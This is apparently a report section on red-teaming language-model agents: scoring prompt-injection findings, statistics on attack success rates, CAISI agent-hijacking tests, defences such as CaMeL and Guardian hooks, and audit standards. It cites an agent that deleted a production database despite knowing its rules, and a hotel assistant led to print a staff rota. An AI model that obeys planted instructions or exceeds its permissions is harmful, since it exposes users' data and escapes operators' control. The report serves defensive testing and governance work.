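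OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or using the decimal to rank findings within a severity band, because the steps on the scale are not equal in size. The advice is sound, though the AIVSS formula itself adds and multiplies numbers from scales with unequal steps. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC method for assessing agents, to be used alongside the score.

AIVSS has no input for a measured success rate, which is its main problem when scoring an attack that works only sometimes. OWASP writes that unpredictable behaviour requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the only related input is the non-determinism factor, which raises the score. If the online assistant obeyed the attacker in the same way every time, that factor would be 0, and the finding would lose almost 0.8 points and drop to Medium. A team that uses AIVSS to decide what to fix could therefore put an unreliable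 attack ahead of a reliable one, even if erratic agents are harder to test and contain, as OWASP could argue.

Second-hand descriptions of AIVSS also need checking. A post on the programming site DEV Community gives a formula that averages the CVSS score and the factor sum. For OWASP's example of a poisoned memory (CVSS 5.8, F = 7.5), that formula gives 6.5, while version 0.8 gives 8.9. The security company Spektion says that AIVSS depends on a published CVE, but OWASP scores examples that have none, and a red team can work out the CVSS score itself. Spektion also sees it as a strength that each organisation does its own AI-specific calculation. This fits the score to a particular deployment, but a vendor and its customer can then reach different scores for the same flaw. A record that uses AIVSS should therefore include the version and all the inputs.

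### How sure is a success rate?

If the testers ran their 20 attempts on the booking assistant again, they might succeed 12 times or 16 times. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's version of the interval is suitable for small samples and for rates near zero. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is:

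(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 successes in 20 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 48 to 85 per cent. For 140 in 200, also 70 per cent, it runs from 63 to 76 per cent. The lower end for 20 attempts is below one half, so the testers can't be sure that the attack works in "most instances", and their choice of None for Attack Requirements is less well supported than it looked.

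The interval accounts only for random variation between attempts. A new model version, a changed system prompt or a different wording of the attack could move the true success rate well outside it.

An attack that fails in every trial may still work some of the time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Twenty failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 15 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 failures. The same limits apply when a team retests a fix.

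### Correcting for an automated judge

The testers could see for themselves whether the booking assistant had printed the rota. A team that makes thousands of attempts usually has another model judge the answers, and the judge makes mistakes. It has a true-positive rate, the share of real successes that it recognises, and a false-positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The observed rate mixes the two:

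observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge reports success in 10 per cent of attempts, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and a true-positive rate of 90 per cent. The true success rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, about 59 would really succeed, and the judge would detect 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 941 failures as successes, so nearly half of the successes it reports would be wrong.

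The team has to estimate the judge's error rates from hand-marked answers, and when attacks rarely succeed, small errors in those estimates greatly change the calculated true rate. In the example, the true rate drops to 2.4 per cent if the false-positive rate is 8 per cent and rises to 9.1 per cent if it is 2 per cent. If the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means that the estimates are too rough or that the judge behaves differently on the answers being tested. The hand-marked answers should come from the same kind of attack as the one being tested, because a judge that is good at detecting leaked passwords may be poor at detecting usable instructions for fraud.

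Testers rarely need the formula for a single finding. They can read every answer the judge marked as a success and discard any it mislabeled, then read a sample of the other answers to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 2 per cent per try, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

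Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose a malicious e-mail always works on 2 per cent of mailboxes, because of how those users have set up their assistants, and never works on the others. Sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen mailbox gives a 2 per cent chance of at least one success. Sending it once to each of 100 randomly chosen mailboxes gives an 87 per cent chance. Attackers can also improve their chances by changing their wording after a failure, and a provider can reduce those chances by blocking an account after several suspicious requests.

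In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attack attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests on agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging tool Slack. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task from its user and came across data containing a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction.

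The institute fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added planted tasks with more serious consequences: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out large amounts of user data, and writing personalised phishing e-mails to everyone the user was due to meet. It released the extended code, which NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* describes.

The institute then worked with red teamers from the UK's AISI to write new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so that the result would not just reflect the tasks they had practised on. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A team that had stopped at the existing attacks would have accurately reported 11 per cent but badly underestimated what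 a determined attacker could do.

The institute tested repeated tries on five planted tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing and deleting files for ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent after one try at each task and 80 per cent after 25.

This rise is smaller than the formula would suggest. If each task had a 57 per cent chance on every try and the tries were independent, 25 tries would make success practically certain for all five. The average reached only 80 per cent, so either the tasks had very different rates or the tries were not independent. CAISI's breakdown shows that the rates did differ widely. Four tasks that eventually succeed and one that never does would average 80 per cent, as would other combinations. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore exaggerates the effect of repetition, and a team should calculate the figure separately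 for each task. CAISI also recommends looking at tasks individually because the harm differs so much. Running a malicious script, for example, was dangerous and often succeeded.

The model in these tests dates from October 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, so a model could fail once and still have a very low failure rate. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on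 weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack that succeeds against a robust model is therefore worth retesting on the other models a company uses, even if it took thousands of attempts to find.

### Inside the score or beside it?

Teams have practical reasons to include the success rate in the severity score. Many sort their work by one number, and a rate recorded elsewhere is easy to ignore. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts may also be less urgent than one that works every time, but if both have the same impacts, their base scores will reflect little of that difference.

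Multiplying the base score by the success rate gives poor results. A flaw with a score of 9.3 and a success rate of 2 per cent would end up at 0.19, near the bottom of the Low band, although an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Using the chance of at least one success in k tries avoids this mistake, but k depends on the deployment. A public chatbot may allow thousands of tries a day, while an internal tool that reads one supplier's report each month allows twelve a year. The vendor who sets the base score doesn't know which kind of deployment a customer has.

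The success rate also depends on how good the attackers were. The jump from 11 to 81 per cent came from better attacks on the same model. If the rate were part of the severity score, a weak or careless red team would make the product look safer, and a vendor could hire one on purpose. The impact of a successful attack depends less on the testers, since a leaked customer database is equally serious whether they needed two attempts or two hundred.

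The success rate should be reported beside the severity score. The tester should score the flaw as it stands when the attack succeeds, using the Attack Requirements metric for the coarse distinction that CVSS allows, and report the number of successes and attempts with a confidence interval. The system's operators can then work out the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, given how many their deployment permits. If they can't limit attempts, they should plan as if even an attack that succeeds 2 per cent of the time will work. If they can, a limit may give them time for a proper fix, provided that the attacker can't get round it by opening more accounts or by sending the same e-mail to everyone in the company.

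## How does a finding lead to a fix, and how is the fix tested?

Engineers can usually fix a finding in more than one place. To keep its staff rota private, the hotel chain could switch to a model that resists such requests better, filter what guests type, stop the booking assistant from opening internal pages, or watch the logs and react. Some of these fixes depend on another company, and some leave the attack possible in a different form.

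Mitigations in MITRE ATLAS have identifiers that start with AML.M. The table groups the mitigations most relevant to language models by where they act. The matches with OWASP entries are based on a comparison of what each entry covers and don't come from MITRE.

| Where the fix acts | ATLAS mitigations | Findings it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) | Jailbreaks, LLM01, agents that exceed their scope (ASI10) |
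| Instructions and filters | Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021), Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), input and output validation (AML.M0033) | LLM01, LLM02, LLM07, LLM10 |
| Limits on reach | Permissions (AML.M0026 to M0028), human approval (AML.M0029), tool limits after untrusted data (AML.M0030), memory hardening (AML.M0031), segmentation (AML.M0032), resource limits (AML.M0036) | LLM03, LLM06, ASI01 to ASI03, ASI05, ASI06 |
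| Monitoring | AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) | Whatever gets past the other layers |

Supply-chain and poisoning findings (LLM04 and LLM05) need earlier fixes, such as an inventory of every component (AML.M0023) and a history of each dataset (AML.M0025).

Two cross-references in the ATLAS file can mislead anyone who copies them. The guardrails entry lists AI Telemetry Logging as AML.M0021, which is the number for Generative AI Guidelines. The entry on resource limits cites Unbounded Consumption by its 2025 number, LLM10.

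### Training the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to prioritise the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool results. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as services, 50 of them on defences. Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, put reserved markers around data and train the model to ignore any instructions between them.

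Training is often the main remedy for harmful text, such as the bank chatbot's scam message, because there is no tool or permission to remove. Training also matters for agents that overstep their limits without an attacker's influence, because a sandbox can contain that behavior but doesn't correct it.

Training makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out, and customers mostly can't do this training themselves. Of the training methods that Zhou and colleagues describe, a company that doesn't train the main model can use only Jatmo, which fine-tunes a base model for a single task so that the model never learns to follow instructions in general. A hotel that rents a general-purpose model has to report the flaw to the provider and wait for a fix. MITRE warns that fine-tuning can remove alignment a model had already learned, so a company that adapts a model should retest its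 old findings afterwards.

Developers sometimes publish prompt-injection success rates in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. These rates can help buyers compare models if the developer used the same attacks and number of tries on each. They can't show that a finding in the hotel's product is fixed, because the product adds its own tools, documents and instructions. Buyers also have reason to ask who wrote the attacks the developer used, given CAISI's tests of new attacks on an unchanged model.

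### Instructions and filters

MITRE distinguishes guidelines from guardrails. Guidelines are written instructions to the model, such as to treat retrieved pages as untrusted data. They are easy to add, but a model can break a rule that it can state correctly. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, describes a coding agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, although it could list the exact safety rules it had violated.

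Guardrails are checks around the model that can inspect the user's message, retrieved documents, tool calls and the final answer. They suit findings with a recognisable sign, such as an account number in an answer or a script in text that a browser will display.

Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to judge the content. A rule that accepts only an eight-digit booking number works however an attacker phrases the request. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions has to interpret language, so an attacker can try to fool it along with the model it protects. Filters that pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who adapt to the filter.

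Few published evaluations fully test defences against attackers who adapt to them. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, 20 of which were meant to keep a model's behaviour within its rules, including filters, training methods and system designs. Of those 20, five had a full evaluation against adapting attackers, seven had a partial one and eight had none. Only 15 of the 50 had been tested on a production service, so a team that installs one may be the first to find out how well it works in a real product.

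### Limits on reach

Steve Wilson says in OWASP's September announcement that security should be built on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, advises limiting what a fooled agent can reach before it acts. Zenity sells products for this purpose, but the advice fits many of the findings described so far, including the hotel example, where the assistant couldn't print the rota without access to it.

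MITRE's permission entries cover three situations. An agent with elevated rights should have only those its task requires. An agent that acts for one user should have no permission that the user lacks. A tool shared by several agents should take on the restrictions of whichever agent calls it. EchoLeak shows a limit of the second rule, because an assistant with only its user's permissions can still send the user's files to an attacker who e-mails the user.

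Another entry, AML.M0030, addresses that problem by restricting tools once untrusted data enters the model's context. After reading an outside e-mail, a scheduling agent could still check calendars but would need the user's confirmation before cancelling anything.

Human approval works only if the person sees the action before it happens and has time to judge it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that an agent may search, call other services and delegate work within a single run, so a checkpoint at the end comes after the decisions that mattered. When requests are frequent, people also start to approve them without reading. MITRE suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences, from very little for minor repetitive tasks to several approvers in different organisations for the most serious ones. Software can assist the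 approver, but MITRE wants a person to make the final decision. The automated reply in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra would not have met that standard.

For agents that run code, MITRE recommends a sandbox with limited network access, built from a clean image before each run. Rebuilding the sandbox removes anything an attacker left behind in the previous run. Memory that lasts between sessions needs different protection, including a record of where each entry came from and a known-good version to restore.

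MITRE advises setting resource limits for the whole workflow, including retries, parallel tasks, delegation and spending. None of the 50 defences in Zhou and colleagues' review addresses attacks on availability or cost, so engineers have little research to guide them in setting these limits.

Limiting a model's tools and permissions does not prevent harmful answers that need no tools. It also helps less when the job requires the dangerous permission. For example, an assistant that replies to customers by e-mail needs permission to send e-mail, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

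### Monitoring

MITRE recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs. For agents, it also recommends logging the intermediate steps, tool use, data access and the agent's identity. Logs let a company notice an attack that got through, work out what happened and limit further damage. They also help with findings that nobody can fully fix yet, including capability findings, for which the developer needs to know how people are using the model.

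A log can't undo an action, and nobody can read one in nine seconds. Logs may also contain customer data, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the data itself.

### Filtering compared with separation by design

With a filter, untrusted text still reaches the model that chooses the actions, and the filter has to catch whatever is dangerous in it. CaMeL, one of the designs that Zhou and colleagues describe, keeps the text away from that model. It works in three steps:

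1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and what the program may do with it.
3. When the program needs something from an e-mail or web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model can't choose tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time proposed in a colleague's e-mail and book a room. The program to extract the time, check the room and make the booking is complete before any model reads the e-mail, so an instruction in the e-mail to cancel next week's meetings can't add a step. Text in the e-mail could still make the quarantined model return the wrong time, so the design protects the sequence of actions better than the accuracy of the data. When a wrong value would be dangerous, such as the address for a confidential file, a policy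 can check the interpreter's record of where the value came from.

CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance to injection, and developers can add it to a commercial model without the provider's help, but it makes the system less flexible. CaMeL can't carry out a request like "Do whatever this e-mail asks", because the steps would have to come from untrusted text. A support agent that follows customers' instructions may need to take steps from such text.

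The best filters have different drawbacks, namely extra refusals and computation. Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters that Anthropic developed against jailbreaks. According to Zhou and colleagues, red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and increased computation by 23.7 per cent. The red-teaming result and the refusal and computation figures therefore describe different versions.

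A filter of this kind fails on a few requests of many kinds, while CaMeL cannot do some kinds of task at all. An average task-completion rate can hide that difference, because it depends on how many test tasks need the flexibility that CaMeL removes. A company should test both designs on its own tasks before choosing.

The two also protect against different attackers. CaMeL guards against a third party who plants text, and it treats the user's request as trusted. In the hotel's case the user was the attacker, so the privileged model could write a program that opens the staff page. A restriction on the page-opening tool would stop that, and a filter might stop it too. RobustRAG, another design in the review, is narrower still. It gets an answer from each retrieved passage separately and combines the answers, which guarantees that a limited number of corrupted passages can't change the result.

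### The Agent Control Standard

Companies that can't rebuild their agents can attach checks to them, but each agent platform does this in its own way. A group coordinated by Zenity staff launched the Agent Control Standard (ACS) on 27 May 2026 as an attempt at a common method, and OWASP announced on 2 September that the group had donated it. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the aim as safety policies that a company can move between agent frameworks and enforce while the agent runs.

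The central mechanism is the hook. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, explains it as a call that the agent's host software makes before an action takes place. The host sends the details to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, and waits for its verdict. For the hotel, the sequence would be:

1. A guest asks for the staff page, and the model requests the tool that opens web addresses.
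2. Before it opens anything, the host sends the Guardian the tool's name and the address.
3. The Guardian compares the address with a list of the hotel's public pages and returns "deny".
4. The host leaves the page unopened and adds the step to the session's record.

The draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has 16 hooks for events such as user messages, tool calls, document retrieval, writes to memory and the start of a sub-agent. The possible verdicts are allow, deny, modify, ask and defer. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a very similar specification, gives an example of "modify" in which an agent requests every field of every customer record and the Guardian changes the query to return only the identifiers and names of 100 customers. This reduces the damage of an attack, though 100 names may still be a leak.

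Only part of the draft is mandatory. Every conforming system must report the start and end of a session, a user message or other trigger, tool calls and their results, and the agent's response. Reporting writes to memory is only recommended, so a product could conform without reporting to its Guardian the writes an attacker uses to poison the agent's memory. The core also links the session's entries in a chain of hashes, which makes later tampering detectable. But it doesn't require the hashes to cover each request's contents, and an auditor who needs that has to ask for the optional ACS-Audit profile. Another profile, ACS-Provenance, labels data with its origin, and a Guardian needs it to enforce rules like CaMeL's. A claim that a product supports ACS is therefore of little use unless it gives the version and lists the profiles.

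ACS standardises the connection, but the company or its supplier still has to write the policy. If the Guardian is itself a language model, an attacker may be able to fool it too. The Guardian also depends on what the host reports. Gen, a security company, found that it could block an action on one agent platform but could not see the same action on another, because the second platform never reported it. Gen has a competing proposal, the AI Agent Runtime Safety Standard.

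There is little evidence of ACS adoption. Fogel writes that Pillar Security is adopting ACS across its platform, but Pillar is a founding contributor and sells runtime protection. Resilient Cyber reports that the major coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, already have hooks. These should make ACS easier to adopt, but an agent can have hooks without conforming to the standard. The roadmap in one public copy of the Agent Control Standard code repository lists a sample Guardian for version 1 and an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" for version 3. That copy may be out of date, since the launch announcement mentions open-source reference implementations.

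Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification, which defines where and how an agent's policies take effect, is also abbreviated to ACS, so a finding record should spell out the name.

### Retesting the fix

If the hotel's engineers block only the exact prompt in the testers' report, all 20 attempts will fail, but the assistant can still open internal pages, so the finding remains unresolved.

In July 2026 MITRE added an entry on red teaming, AML.M0035. In it, MITRE advises teams to assign each finding to an owner, track the repair, retest the corrected system and, where appropriate, turn confirmed failures into regression tests, which engineers rerun after later changes. MITRE also tells testers to remove accounts, altered data and persistent instructions when they finish. Without this clean-up, the retest could be misleading, because an old instruction in the assistant's memory could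 make a good fix appear to fail, or a block on the testers' account could hide that the attack still works.

Replaying the original attack is the first step. The testers then need variants that the engineers haven't seen, chosen to show what the fix depends on:

| What the testers change | Example | What a successful attack would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Another language, or a request spread over several messages | The filter recognises one phrasing |
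| Route | The instruction arrives in a hotel review | The filter covers only the guest's own messages |
| Target | A different internal page | The engineers blocked a single address |
| Tool | A search tool that also reads internal pages | The restriction applies to only one tool |

Engineers will tune the system to any test they can see, so the team should hold some variants back for the final check and replace them once it has shared them. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and reporting how many queries and how much computation the attacker had. The hotel should therefore show the testers the new filter before they try to get past it.

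Twenty failed attempts are too few to show that an attack no longer works. But if the engineers have restricted the tool with a fixed rule, rewording the prompt hundreds of times is a poor use of effort. Testers should assume the model will request any page and test the rule directly, for example with a public page that redirects to an internal one.

The record should count how often the model misbehaves separately from how often harm results. If the assistant still requests the staff page in 13 of 20 attempts and the host refuses every time, the rota is safe but the model is as easy to redirect as before. The hotel needs to know this before it gives the assistant another tool. The whole product also needs a retest, even if each safeguard passed on its own. Zhou and colleagues found no study that tested how defences at different layers of a service work together.

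### Measuring lost usefulness

A booking assistant that refuses every request would pass all of these security tests. The team therefore also needs to run a set of ordinary tasks before and after the fix, under the same conditions. The set should include harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a guest asking when reception staff are on duty.

Suppose the assistant completes 184 of 200 tasks before the fix and 171 afterwards, a loss of 6.5 percentage points. A task-by-task comparison shows 16 new failures and three new successes. If the fix made no difference, random variation would tend to produce similar numbers of each, so 16 against three suggests a real loss. Engineers can also look for a pattern in the 16 failures. If most of them involve guests writing in Turkish, the filter is probably mistaking the language for a sign of an attack, and the loss for those guests is much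 larger than the overall figure.

The comparison should also include delay, cost, the number of approval requests, and how well the assistant performs during an attack. If the assistant stops working whenever it reads a planted instruction, anyone who can post a hotel review can disable it by putting an instruction there.

### Closing a finding or accepting the risk

MITRE's red-team entry includes no threshold for closing a finding and no rule on who may accept the risk that remains. A team has to set its own criteria, preferably before the retest, when nobody yet has a result to defend. One workable set is:

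| Result of the retest | Status |
|---|---|
| The original prompt fails, but nobody has tried variants | Open |
| The attack still works, but less often or with less harm | Reduced, with the new rate and impact |
| The harmful action is no longer possible, and direct tests of the restriction found no way round it | Fixed |
| A named person decides to live with what remains | Accepted, with a review date |

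Many prompt-injection findings can only be marked "reduced" because the remaining flaw is in the model. Accepting the remaining risk is reasonable when the potential harm is small, or when the usefulness lost to a further fix would outweigh the harm it prevented. Acceptance is harder to justify when attackers have unlimited tries and one success would be disastrous, however low the measured success rate is.

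The person who accepts the risk should be responsible for the activity it threatens and have the authority to switch the system off. The red team and the engineers can advise, but they shouldn't accept the risk themselves, since both have an interest in closing the ticket. At the hotel, the head of reservations might own the assistant, but a leaked rota harms the staff, so whoever is responsible for staff data should agree as well. If the model's developer declines to fix a flaw, the hotel still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

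The acceptance should include the attack's remaining success rate, the worst harm the testers demonstrated, and the fixes the company rejected, with its reasons, so that an auditor can check them. It should lapse when the model, the tools or the users change. A hotel may tolerate the risk that a guest can make its assistant write pirate poems, but it should reconsider that risk before letting the assistant issue refunds.

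## Which governance and audit standards accept red-team results as evidence?

An auditor checks an organisation's practices against written requirements and needs evidence for each conclusion. Red-team results can serve as evidence under all the standards below, but few specify how often a red team must test or who must be in it. Several are voluntary guidance or unfinished drafts, so an organisation can't get a certificate for following them.

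### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the framework as voluntary. NIST issues no certificates for it, but a customer can write it into a contract, and an internal auditor can use it to judge a company's procedures.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the framework's four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibilities, writes policies and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and under Manage, it decides what to do about the risks it has found. NIST expects organisations to repeat this work throughout the system's life.

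Each function has numbered subcategories that describe an outcome. A red-team finding feeds mainly those under Measure and Manage. The hotel chain whose booking assistant printed the staff rota could use that one finding in several places:

| Subcategory | Outcome the framework describes | What the hotel can show |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.7 | The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience | The test report, with 14 successes in 20 attempts |
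| MEASURE 2.10 | It examines and documents privacy risk | The staff details that a guest could read |
| MANAGE 1.2 | It prioritises risks by impact, likelihood and available resources | The severity score, the success rate and the place in the repair queue |
| MANAGE 1.3 | It plans a response to high-priority risks, such as mitigating or accepting them | The new limit on the page-opening tool, or a signed acceptance |
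| MANAGE 1.4 | It documents the risk that remains for users and for downstream buyers | A note that the model still follows such requests |
| MANAGE 3.2 | It monitors the pre-trained models it builds on | A retest after each update from the model's provider |

In MANAGE 1.2, NIST asks for both impact and likelihood, which is another reason to keep the success rate separate from the severity score. The success rate is only part of the likelihood, which also depends on whether anyone tries the attack.

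The AI RMF also covers findings that the security catalogues handle badly. A bank chatbot's scam message and an agent's attack on systems outside its scope both belong under MEASURE 2.6, which deals with safety. MANAGE 2.4 adds that somebody should have the means and the responsibility to switch such an agent off.

According to NIST's MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A company's own red team can therefore supply the evidence. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines AI red teaming more narrowly, as a *third-party* evaluation. An in-house exercise could satisfy NIST's wording but not CISA's definition, so a red-team report should name the testers' employer.

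NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and organisations may select the subcategories that suit them. An auditor who finds no security evaluation under MEASURE 2.7 should therefore first ask whether the company chose to apply that subcategory. If it did, the missing evaluation is a gap.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes. Those instructions don't concern security testing, but one category under Govern is about workforce diversity, and deleting it could change the numbering. Records should therefore cite version 1.0 along with the subcategory.

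### How AI 600-1 words its red-teaming actions

The Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, which NIST published in July 2024, lists suggested actions under many of the subcategories. The identifier MS-2.7-007 means the seventh action under MEASURE 2.7. These actions are the most useful for a red team:

- MS-2.7-007 tells organisations to "perform AI red-teaming to assess resilience" against three groups of threats. These are abuse of the system to attack others (with phishing messages, for example), attacks on generative AI such as prompt injection, and attacks on machine learning in general, such as data poisoning.
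- MS-4.2-001 calls for adversarial testing "at a regular cadence".
- MS-1.3-003 asks organisations to verify that the people who run such exercises are not directly involved in developing the same model.
- MG-1.3-002 suggests red-teaming as one way to monitor whether risk controls still work.

The hotel's test covers only one item in the list under MS-2.7-007. A company that cites this action for a prompt-injection test should say that it tested only for prompt injection, or a reader may assume that the test also covered data poisoning. The word "regular" in MS-4.2-001 is even less specific, since a test every five years is regular. An auditor can check whether the company set an interval and kept to it, but can't use MS-4.2-001 to argue that the interval is too long.

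Two less obvious suggested actions help an auditor judge the quality of the evidence. MS-2.8-002 is to document the instructions given to red-teamers. If the hotel told its testers to leave the payment tool alone, the lack of payment findings in their report is not evidence that the tool is secure. MS-2.7-006 is to measure how many recommendations from security checks the organisation carries out. That figure is easy to improve by making fewer or easier recommendations, so an auditor should read it together with the findings.

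NIST says in the profile's appendix that red-team results need further analysis before an organisation uses them in governance and decision-making, and that their quality depends on the team's background and expertise. It describes exercises carried out by members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, and people working with generative AI. For the hotel, a large group of guests might find failures that a security specialist would not think to look for, while the specialist is more likely to find the route to the internal network.

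In October 2023 an executive order called for "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). AI 600-1 is much looser, because its red-teaming actions set no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark. Another action, GV-1.3-002, calls for organisations to set their own minimum thresholds for approving a deployment. This flexibility is reasonable for a document that has to suit organisations as different as hotels and hospitals, but two companies can follow the same action and produce evidence of very different strength.

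A newer draft, NIST AI 200-2, may help companies design better tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. The method is an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, so it is unlikely to make results from different companies easier to compare. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

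### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

Two other NIST projects would connect red-team findings to ordinary security work. Both are unfinished, and both now have new names. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed "SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). The project's page attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST has not altered documents it had already issued, so a citation should use the title printed on the document. The new name does not mean that the overlays now cover a different kind of system.

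The other project is the Cyber AI Profile, or IR 8596, which NIST's website now calls the Cyber SI Profile. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The document is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions on it in April and May, and the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

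The outcomes in the draft that matter for a red-team finding include ID.RA-01 and ID.IM-02. ID.RA-01 covers identifying, validating and recording vulnerabilities, and Megas and colleagues give it priority 1 in all three areas because AI brings new classes of vulnerability. ID.IM-02 covers improvements that come out of security tests, including AI red teaming and joint testing with suppliers of models and data. It gets only priority 3 for securing AI systems, with the remark that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Megas and colleagues probably rank it low because they think AI changes the practice little, since a company should learn from any security test.

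ID.RA-07 covers changes to a system. The draft says it can be impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result. This is a strong reason to test when the system changes as well as on a schedule. If the hotel tests in January and its provider replaces the model in February, the January report covers a model the hotel no longer uses.

The draft also repeatedly cites Supply Chain as LLM03, its number in OWASP's 2025 list. That number now belongs to Excessive Agency.

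The overlays would be more detailed. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies use for their information systems, and an overlay adapts those controls to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, control CA-8 requires penetration testing at a frequency that the organisation defines. An overlay for AI agents could set that frequency and add indirect prompt injection to the test, which would give assessors specific requirements to check.

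NIST proposes five AI overlays, none of which exists yet. They would cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The only outline on the project's page, from January 2026, is for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, so it is of little help to a team that tests chatbots. The overlays will also concentrate on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a jailbreak that only produces a scam message will probably fit them as badly as it fits CVSS.

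### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard published in December 2023, does not require red-teaming by name. Clause 8.2 requires risk assessments at planned intervals and when the organisation proposes significant changes. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what it will measure, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A calls for the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and the criteria for using those measures.

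An organisation compares the controls it needs with those in Annex A and must justify any it leaves out. It records these choices in a Statement of Applicability, one of the first documents an auditor reads.

Suppose the hotel chain's procedure under A.6.2.4 requires an independent team to attack the booking assistant before every release, and forbids release while a high-severity finding is open. The auditor can ask for the list of releases, the matching red-team reports and the decisions that followed. If the March release has no report, the hotel has broken its own procedure, and the auditor can record a nonconformity. The successful attack on the staff rota is not in itself a nonconformity, and may even be good evidence for the hotel, because it shows that the procedure found a flaw and that somebody dealt with it.

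Because the hotel's own promise supplies the detail that the standard omits, a company that promises thorough tests is easier to fault than one that promises vague ones. Auditors can counter this by asking whether the chosen tests are adequate for the risks that the company itself identified. A company that rates prompt injection as a major risk but doesn't test for it has a weak answer.

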